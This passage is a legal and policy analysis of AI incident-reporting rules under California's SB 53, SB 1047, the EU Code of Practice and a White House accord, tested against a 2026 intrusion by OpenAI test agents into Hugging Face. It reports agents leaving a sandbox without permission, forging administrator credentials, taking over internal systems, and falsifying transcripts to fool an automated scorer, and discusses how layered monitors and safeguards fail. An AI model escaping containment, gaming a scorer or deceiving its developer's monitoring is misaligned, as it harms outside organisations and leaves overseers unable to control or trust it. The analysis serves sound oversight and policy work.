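OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the ambiguity in its framework does not help it much. Fair notice protects companies from a regulator's unclear text, but OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. If the clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI may also have had to publish it as a material modification, with a justification. OpenAI's position is stronger if the clarification only recorded how its staff had always applied the rule, which internal documents might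 show.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under SB 53. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, it commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
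- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

For each kind, OpenAI assigns the model a tier from one to three, and the tier determines the safeguards.

In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July, or for GPT-6 Astra in September. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not include an assessment of loss of control.

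OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the governance framework described how its practices matched specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the tiers are missing.

OpenAI could argue that it assigned the tiers internally and never promised to publish them. That might answer the claim that it broke its framework, but SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must cover their assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework and the results, as Mondaq explains. OpenAI should therefore have reported the outcome if it assessed Astra for loss of control, and it appears to have broken the framework if it made no such assessment.

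The allegation about cyber risk is weaker, because OpenAI published a detailed rating of Astra under its other policy and could argue that the rating addressed the same risk. The allegation about manipulation is harder to judge, because not every kind of manipulation creates a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

The penalty depends partly on how the state counts violations. The maximum would be $3 million if it counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier separately, for 12 violations.

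Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to" the companies to choose their rules, and that the law only requires them to follow through. That makes the September complaint a useful test, because the state would only have to decide whether OpenAI had carried out and published the assessments it described, not whether Astra was safe.

### How California has responded

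In February the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. State lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was unclear whether AI companies were following state law.

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, but does not mention SB 53 or the Midas Project's complaints.

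The suit shows another way to enforce a voluntary promise. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that Bonta alleges OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. If a statement misled the public, the state does not have to prove that the statement appeared in a framework or that a critical safety incident occurred. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

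IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. That is a small fraction of the maximum penalty under SB 53, though a court may find many violations. The state is also seeking a court order that would change OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides only a civil penalty for breaking a framework. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

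The investigation also led OpenAI to disclose more than 80 cases, previously unknown to the public, in which its agents escaped its control in tests, according to an IBTimes UK report on the complaint. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office says it still does not know the full scale of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

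### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
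- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord does not require a company to report incidents to the government, other companies or the public. The only reports it mentions go to the company's own board. If an outside auditor found that a model had broken into another company's servers, the auditor would tell the committee, which would make sure that somebody fixed the problem, but the accord would not require anyone to tell the other company.

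Some of the signatories already had a separate arrangement for sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute notes that it is unclear how companies use the agreement. A warning shared under the agreement might help engineers at another laboratory but would not necessarily reach a regulator.

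*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The accord has no legal force of its own because Congress did not enact it and no agency adopted it as a regulation. It provides for no penalties, and it would be hard to treat as a contract because the government promised the companies nothing specific in return.

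The accord's wording would cause problems even if a court could enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. A company could choose a friendly auditor, set a narrow task and still claim to have met its commitments. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, so later documents may be more precise.

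Some of the accord's commitments, however, are specific enough to check, such as having an independent board committee for this purpose. If a signatory told customers that it had set up such a committee when it had not, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could allege deception. A claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove.

A signatory can also make the accord binding on itself in California by copying the commitments into its safety framework. SB 53 requires frameworks to describe the company's use of outside evaluators and its approach to industry best practices. A company that wrote "an external auditor will test our monitoring every year" would have to arrange the audit or face a penalty.

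The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the government's current regulatory approach as light. On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around February 1, 2027. The report could recommend a federal reporting rule, but the force has no power to turn the accord into law.

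### Whether enforceable promises become weaker promises

If a company can be penalized for breaking a promise but not for omitting it, its lawyers have a reason to delete it. SB 53 makes deletion fairly easy because a large developer may weaken its framework at any time, as long as it still covers the required topics and publishes the change with a justification.

Companies also weakened their frameworks when nobody could enforce them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also dropped persuasion from the framework's main risk categories. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, shortly before it released the first model covered by that standard. Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September 2025,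 so the law's penalties cannot explain either change. Competition and the cost of security are more likely reasons.

OpenAI's record since the law took effect is mixed. In February 2026, the company interpreted its framework in a way that reduced the safeguards it had to apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, as the objection would predict. Three months later, however, it published a governance framework that covers loss of control and harmful manipulation. The new framework's four risk categories match the four that the EU Code requires signatories to assess. Legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to promise more, but if the Midas Project is right, the company kept using its older policy and did not carry out part of the new one.

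A few changes at two companies cannot settle the question, and nobody can count the promises that lawyers removed before publication. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, so a stronger law might produce more cautious wording than SB 53 has so far.

The objection is most convincing for precise promises that go beyond what competitors offer. A company that promised to report every near miss within five days would take on a legal risk that its competitors could avoid by promising nothing. That may be one reason OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, since a rule that applies to every large developer puts a company at less of a competitive disadvantage than a promise it makes alone. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes OpenAI as breaking with the assumption that companies prefer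 fewer rules.

The EU Code reduces the problem by giving every signatory the same incident commitments, which no signatory can weaken for itself. A company can still refuse to sign, as Meta did. Large developers cannot opt out of SB 53, but they largely decide what it requires of them. California could limit that discretion by setting minimum commitments for every framework, including which near misses a company must report. Companies could still withdraw promises that go beyond the minimum.

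## Testing the definitions on the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks on its own using software tools.) No human directed the attack, and nobody was hurt. California officials said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. They were almost certainly right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, but it is debatable whether the event qualifies as the fourth, deception of the developer.

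### What happened and who noticed

OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, without the safeguards that normally stop its products from carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

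The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training runs, agents start leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service and get onto the internet without permission. An internal team sees some of this. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a hacking test but advise that the test can continue. |
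| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken control of the internal service, and take it offline. |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes the tests. Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
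| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents inside its own research network. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

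The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. OpenAI (2026) first said the agents were looking for the test answers. The outside investigators later concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This matters under SB 53 because fooling a scorer may count as deceiving the developer.

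### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

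The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, for much of the analysis. They warn that the model may have described the agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. One was whether the agents had taken active steps to conceal what they did. The investigators agreed not to examine:

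- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes

The investigation also did not cover the messages in May or the agents' activity on OpenAI's network after July 13. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

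These limits make it hard to apply a reporting law such as California's, whose 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. To determine that day, an investigator would need to know what OpenAI's staff understood in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The security company CrowdStrike also worked on the response, but as an expert retained to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers.

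### California's four kinds of incident

OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably counts as a frontier model under SB 53 even though the company never released it.

| Kind of incident | What happened | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model, or tampering with it | No reported theft of model weights, and no injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm | An autonomous cyberattack, but no injury and no published estimate of damage near $1 billion | Almost certainly not |
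| Loss of control | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer | Agents faked records and forged credentials | Arguable |

The intrusion fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk well, because it was a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and the agents evaded their developer's control. It does not fit the definition's requirement of scale. Even if any harm is enough once a catastrophic risk has materialised, a lawyer would still have to show that this attack carried a material risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. An intruder with the same access who intended harm might have hurt many of Hugging Face's users, but these agents were trying to raise a test score, and nobody has published evidence that damage on that scale was likely.

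### What the state said on August 10

Two committees of the California Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) provides a transcript. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He said the state had learned of it, and of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, from voluntary public disclosures.

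Snow did not explain how his office had applied the four definitions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, replied by listing some of the law's thresholds, including 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said he could not give a definitive legal classification until the company finished its investigation.

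An official's answer at a hearing is not a regulation, and a court could read the definition differently. A company that relied on such an answer might argue that it lacked fair notice of a stricter reading. But if OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, it could not have relied on Snow's public answer before its deadline, because its 15 days to report ended on August 4, six days before Snow spoke.

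Snow also spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings on how the agents faked their records. OpenAI may already have known about the faking, since the investigators worked from transcripts it had supplied. The public record does not show whether the state reconsidered its view afterwards.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Under SB 53, the model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. There are two kinds of evidence that these agents did.

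**Faked records.** Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was always about fooling the automated scorer, never people. All the successful fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the method, though they could not rule out subtler ones.

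An agent that fools a scorer can still be deceiving the developer. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and a program that looks for cheating is a form of monitoring. OpenAI's staff would also need accurate transcripts to work out what had happened, no matter why the agents altered them.

The definition covers techniques that a model uses "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so it depends on the purpose of the deception, whether or not the deception succeeds. This weakens OpenAI's best answer, which is that its version of the scorer never made this check, so the agents were trying to get past a safeguard that did not exist.

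On July 13, agents forged administrator credentials for OpenAI's internal service. Other agents did the same on July 19 and then gained control of part of the company's research network. In both cases the agents defeated real safeguards. The outside investigators did not cover the events of July 19.

The word "deceptive" is hard to apply here because SB 53 does not define it. Hackers often use stolen or forged credentials. If presenting a false credential to a computer counts as deceiving the developer, most attacks on a developer's own systems would meet this part of the definition. The legislature may have meant something narrower, such as a model that misleads its developer about what it is doing.

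### Whether the hacking test was designed to elicit deception

SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That goes further than the text, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, while ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a software flaw.

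The instructions support the narrower reading. Each agent was instructed to use one specified flaw and told that any other approach would fail. The agents made their own opportunities to deceive OpenAI, whereas a test designed to bring out deception would have included such an opportunity and monitored how they responded. They did so partly because OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

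OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to hack, with safeguards off, and that defeating security controls is the behavior such a test elicits. This argument is stronger for the forged credentials than for the faked records. A broad definition of "deceptive" also strengthens it, which is a problem for anyone who wants the incident to be reportable. If ordinary hacking counts as deception, it is easier to say that a hacking test was designed to elicit deception.

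Even so, the exception probably does not apply here, because OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a target program inside the sandbox, not the systems it used to contain them. If the exception covered everything a model did during a hacking test, a developer would never have to report deception during one, however serious.

### Whether catastrophic risk had materially increased

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This is the hardest condition to meet.

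OpenAI's statements support the case for reporting. It called the incident a "warning shot" and the first known case of an automated group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. The investigators found that the agents together achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. Anyone whose risk estimate assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work separately would have had to raise it.

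OpenAI points to the controls on its public products. In a later test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But SB 53 also covers risks from models used inside the company, where those controls were absent, so the result is not decisive.

A stronger objection is that the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk. A few small fakes meant to fool a scorer are weak evidence about the chance of a billion-dollar attack. The forged credentials are stronger evidence, because they helped agents take over systems that OpenAI used to contain its models. Still, no published assessment connects that access to harm on the scale SB 53 requires.

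OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not reporting, and the state's conclusion is defensible, but so is the opposite one. Developers should take this into account, since filing a short, confidential report is far less burdensome than arguing about the word "deceptive" in court.

### What the law was meant to cover

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and a law that did so would overwhelm the office with reports of stolen laptops and phishing emails. But the statement does not explain why the law should exclude an autonomous attack by a developer's own models on another company.

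Bauer-Kahan was more critical at the hearing, saying the law appeared to leave "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about cyberattacks and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She did not name a company that had broken the law. She also said no company had met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. If she meant the threshold for computing power, the companies would have had nothing to comply with then.

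She also applied the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion to loss of control, although one injury is enough for that category. The difference does not change the result for Hugging Face, but it would for a similar attack on a hospital.

Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably give the state more information than SB 53 would. She was right about the level of detail, since OpenAI published 37 pages and an SB 53 report needs only a short description. But a company decides whether to make a voluntary disclosure, and OpenAI made this one after its victim had already gone public. KQED points out that other developers' silence does not mean their models have never escaped. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on August 3 Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks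 by their agents.

A developer can easily miss such an incident, as Anthropic did. Its witness, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. A contractor had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. One of the models was not a frontier model, so SB 53 might not have applied to it even if somebody had been hurt.

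### The EU definition and the Code of Practice

It is doubtful whether the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers the intrusion. The Act exempts most research and testing on models not yet on the market, and about 95 percent of the agents ran on the internal research model. The case for applying the Act is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

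The intrusion would also have to involve one of the harms that the Act lists. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The cost of rebuilding its systems might amount to serious harm to property, but no figure is public. If the agents took personal data, OpenAI might have infringed EU data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Lindsay told the hearing that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, which does not rule out some access.

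The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, fits the intrusion much better because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies even if no one is injured. OpenAI learned of its models' role in the intrusion on July 20, so a first report to the European Commission's AI Office was due by July 25. If OpenAI filed on July 25 and had not yet resolved the incident, its first update was due by August 22.

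It is not publicly known whether OpenAI made such a report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which might include the AI Office. OpenAI's July 21 blog post came within the five days but was not a report to the AI Office.

If OpenAI sent nothing, it probably broke its commitment under the Code but did not necessarily violate the Act. Either way, the Commission did not yet have the power to fine it in July.

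### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *SB 1047* (June 2024), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quoted current and former employees of AI companies who warned of losing control of autonomous systems. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful". He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

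The text supports him for the most part. In the version that reached the governor, a developer had to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of several ways. Two of them describe the intrusion closely:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls

SB 1047 did not require an injury or deception, and its definition had no exception for evaluations. But it did require an increased risk of critical harm, which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI could have disputed that the intrusion increased this risk, as it could under SB 53. Wiener's claim is therefore likely but not certain.

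The deadline might have mattered more than the definition. SB 1047 would have required developers to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that one had occurred. If that period began on July 20, the report would have been due on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

But on July 5 OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that was already a critical failure of controls that increased the risk, the report was due on July 8, three days before agents broke into Hugging Face. The Attorney General's office could hardly have stopped the attack in three days. Preparing the report might have helped, because someone would have had to ask what the agents were doing on that service before the tests resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the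 leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the weakness in time.

### The delay over an Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it linked its agents to the attack, and informed the public a day later. It was slower in a case involving access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company learned of the access in August 2026 and told the government in September.

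Going by the months alone, the delay could have been anywhere from one to 60 days. The Code's five-day deadline would have applied if the access was a serious cybersecurity breach. California's 15-day deadline would have applied only to a critical safety incident, and accessing a government website without injuring anyone usually doesn't qualify.

Neither deadline would necessarily have helped Australia. SB 53 requires a developer to report to California, not to the organisation whose systems its model entered. Hugging Face had already found the intruder itself by the time OpenAI called, but an organisation that has not noticed an intrusion cannot change its passwords or check what was taken until someone tells it.

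## Writing a definition for AI development

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state officials to convene experts and recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. One task was to update the definition of a critical safety incident to include "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the resulting November report, which recommended widening incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

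The report is not binding, and the legislature would have to approve its proposals, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The official announcement, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for wider reporting but does not define the incidents it would add, so whoever drafts the bill will have to define them.

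### Actual or possible harm

A failure can pass through several stages before it causes harm, and a drafter can set the reporting threshold at any of them. Wei and Heim distinguish a *hazard*, which is a condition inside the system, from a *situation*, in which the hazard meets an outside environment. The later stages are the near miss and the event that causes harm. A gap in a sandbox's network filter is a hazard, and running a hacking test in that sandbox creates a situation. If an agent escapes through the gap and staff stop it before it does harm, the event is a near miss. If the agent wipes another company's server, the event has caused harm.

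For three of its four kinds of incident, SB 53 sets the threshold at the last stage, actual harm. This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. According to the legislature's findings, which ETO AGORA reproduces, timely reports should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Under this threshold, developers need not report a risk until it has caused harm.

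Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give three conditions that together justify reporting before any harm occurs:

- there is little time to intervene
- severe, irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts
- no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm it leads to

Theft of model weights can meet all three. The developer knows that someone has copied the weights but cannot see what the thief does with them, while the police might investigate an attack without knowing which model made it possible. Public health law already works this way for a few diseases. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox to the organization.

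A definition that includes any possible harm is too broad, because almost anything could cause harm with enough bad luck. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer about medicine could kill someone. Wei and Heim don't claim that their similarly broad working definition is ready to use as written. A drafter needs a firmer measure of how close an event came to harm, and the number of safeguards still working is a good candidate.

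### What counts as a single failure

A reactor operator can usually point to the component that failed. In AI development the nearest equivalent is a safeguard, and a developer may rely on several kinds at once:

- refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests and forbidden actions
- access limits on who can use the model, and on the tools, accounts and passwords the model can use
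- monitoring of what goes into the model, what comes out and what it does
- isolation of a model under test in a sandbox

Suppose an agent in a test tries to reach the internet against its instructions, and the sandbox blocks it. Under a rule copied from the US reactor regulations, the developer would not have to report this failure of refusal training, because another safeguard, isolation, was available and worked.

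That exemption depends on the safeguards failing for separate reasons, which is much less safe to assume for AI than for pumps. Every deployment of a model uses the same weights, so a wording that bypasses the refusal training in one copy will probably work on the others. If a hospital chatbot and a coding agent are built on the same model, their refusal training is in effect a single component installed in both.

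A developer might run 5,000 agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping. If the escapes are independent, about five agents will get out, and the developer can be nearly certain that the number won't reach the hundreds. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that lets every agent out, the average number of escapes is still five, but usually none escape and very occasionally all 5,000 do. When the first agent gets out, the developer may not know which case it is facing.

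Different kinds of safeguard are probably more independent than copies of the same one, but they can still share weaknesses. Sidhu and colleagues describe developers' monitoring as a series of layers. Automated classifiers screen inputs and outputs as they arrive, slower classifiers examine anything flagged, and other monitors periodically review the logs. If the developer trained all of these on the same examples of misuse, they may all miss an unfamiliar kind. Isolation and access limits fail in the ways ordinary software does, and one stolen administrator password can defeat both.

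An agent that gets past one safeguard may go on to attack the next, whereas a pump with a broken bearing does nothing to the pump beside it. If both safeguards fail, the agent is the shared cause. The better the agent is at hacking, the less a developer should count on the remaining safeguards.

A usable definition of a single failure would therefore cover only events in which one safeguard failed while another, which the same cause could not have defeated, could still stop the model. The developer should have to show that the second safeguard was independent before treating the event as minor.

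A regulator would need more than public documents to check that claim. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 companies and found that six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, while the other five were vague. The survey covered only published documents, so the companies' actual monitoring may be better.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The reactor rule works partly because it lists the functions that safety equipment performs, such as shutting down the reactor. An operator can ask whether the plant could still perform each one. The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU contain no comparable list.

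A drafter could write a definition for AI development that includes preventing theft of model weights, keeping agents within the systems they have permission to use, withholding help with weapons of mass destruction, and preserving the staff's ability to see what a model is doing and stop it. Companies would argue about the limits of some of these. The same chemistry can help a student or a poisoner, so testing whether a model withholds dangerous help is much harder than testing whether a pump moves water.

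Developers also lack measured failure rates. An operator that tests the same pump every month for years learns roughly how often it fails. An AI safeguard's failure rate depends on how hard somebody tries to break it, and the developer may replace the model before collecting much data. Gomez and colleagues point out that recorded AI incidents are still too few for reliable baselines, and that private developers hold most of the data on everyday use. If a reporting rule depended on the probability of harm, each developer would largely supply its own estimate.

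Finally, people break AI safeguards on purpose. A plant's operators hope a pump will pass its monthly test, but *red-teamers* attack a model to find its weaknesses, so they are doing their job when a safeguard fails. If they get past refusal training in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the developer hasn't had 300 incidents, though it has learned something important about the model.

### Failures during internal tests

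A definition that left out internal testing would miss events like the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a test, but one that covered every failed test would bring the authority mostly red-team results. SB 53 is meant to separate such events from routine test failures based on what an evaluation was designed to elicit, but the argument over ExploitGym showed that this criterion leaves a lot of room for dispute.

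A clearer rule would depend on where a test's effects ended up. The developer would not have to report a test promptly as long as its effects stayed within systems set aside for it. That exemption would end once a model reached any other system, including the developer's own internal network. Engineers could check this against access records without deciding what the test's designers intended. OpenAI would have lost the exemption when its agents first got onto the internet without permission, well before they reached Hugging Face.

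This rule would also cover honest mistakes, such as a contractor leaving a test network connected to the internet. That seems right, because the organisation whose server the model enters is no better off if the connection was an accident.

A developer can apply the rule only if it has monitoring in place, so the monitoring duty that OpenAI proposed in August 2026 would help. The duty was part of the company's request that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. SB 53 already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, so the amendment would partly make an existing expectation explicit.

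A duty to watch for attempts to get around other organisations' security does not require anyone to report them. A drafter could add that requirement by making such an attempt reportable as soon as it affects a system outside the test. OpenAI might accept that, since it has described state laws as a foundation for a later national standard. But in August 2025 the company had warned Newsom about fragmented regulation, in a letter that did not name SB 53, and Diario TI describes the shift since then as a change of emphasis rather than a documented reversal.

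### Named events or a general standard

An engineer can apply a list of named events faster than a general test of risk. Industry also has reason to prefer a list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) asks for definitions precise enough for companies to apply consistently, with concrete thresholds or categories of harm. The forum warns that companies will interpret vague terms differently, making their reports impossible to compare.

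Existing laws show that a definition can be too vague to test or too narrow. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU's category of infringed fundamental-rights obligations because a developer cannot observe such an infringement in its own data. Somebody would first have to list the obligations and decide what counts as breaking each one. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to test, but they leave out, for example, a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm.

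In their procedure, Gomez and colleagues name three events that call for immediate escalation even if no one has been hurt: theft of model weights, a developer losing control of a model, and a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Loss of control still needs a description that an engineer can check. A statute might refer to a model that runs code or uses credentials on a system without authorisation.

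They tried the full eight-part procedure on ten real or alleged incidents to see which would call for an international response. Five did, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. They found gaps this way, but the exercise is modest evidence that the criteria work. The same team wrote and applied the criteria, and ten incidents cannot show how many trivial events the procedure would escalate in daily use. Two of the five incidents that called for an international response, concerning sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, did not reach the required severity in any single category of harm, so those results must have involved considerable judgment.

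A list also covers only what its drafters thought of. SB 53 lists a model that deceives its developer, for instance, but not agents that help one another escape. A general standard can cover the rest if it is narrow enough. The reactor rules have such a standard, which requires an operator to report the loss of a whole safety function even if no emergency follows. An equivalent standard for AI would cover any event that left no working safeguard between a model and serious harm, even if the harm did not occur.

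### Adding repeated events together

Hundreds of agents may try the same thing within an hour, so a definition has to specify what counts as one event. The simplest approach is to count by cause. If 40 agents escape through the same gap in a sandbox, the developer files one report that includes the number of agents.

The same problem may also return weeks later. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and occur within a set period, much as EU banks must, and they distinguish technical, capability and contextual causes. A technical cause might be a single flaw in the sandbox software. A capability cause might be the model's skill at forging passwords, which could get it past quite different software each time. A contextual cause might be a set of impossible tasks that leads agents to look for a way around the rules.

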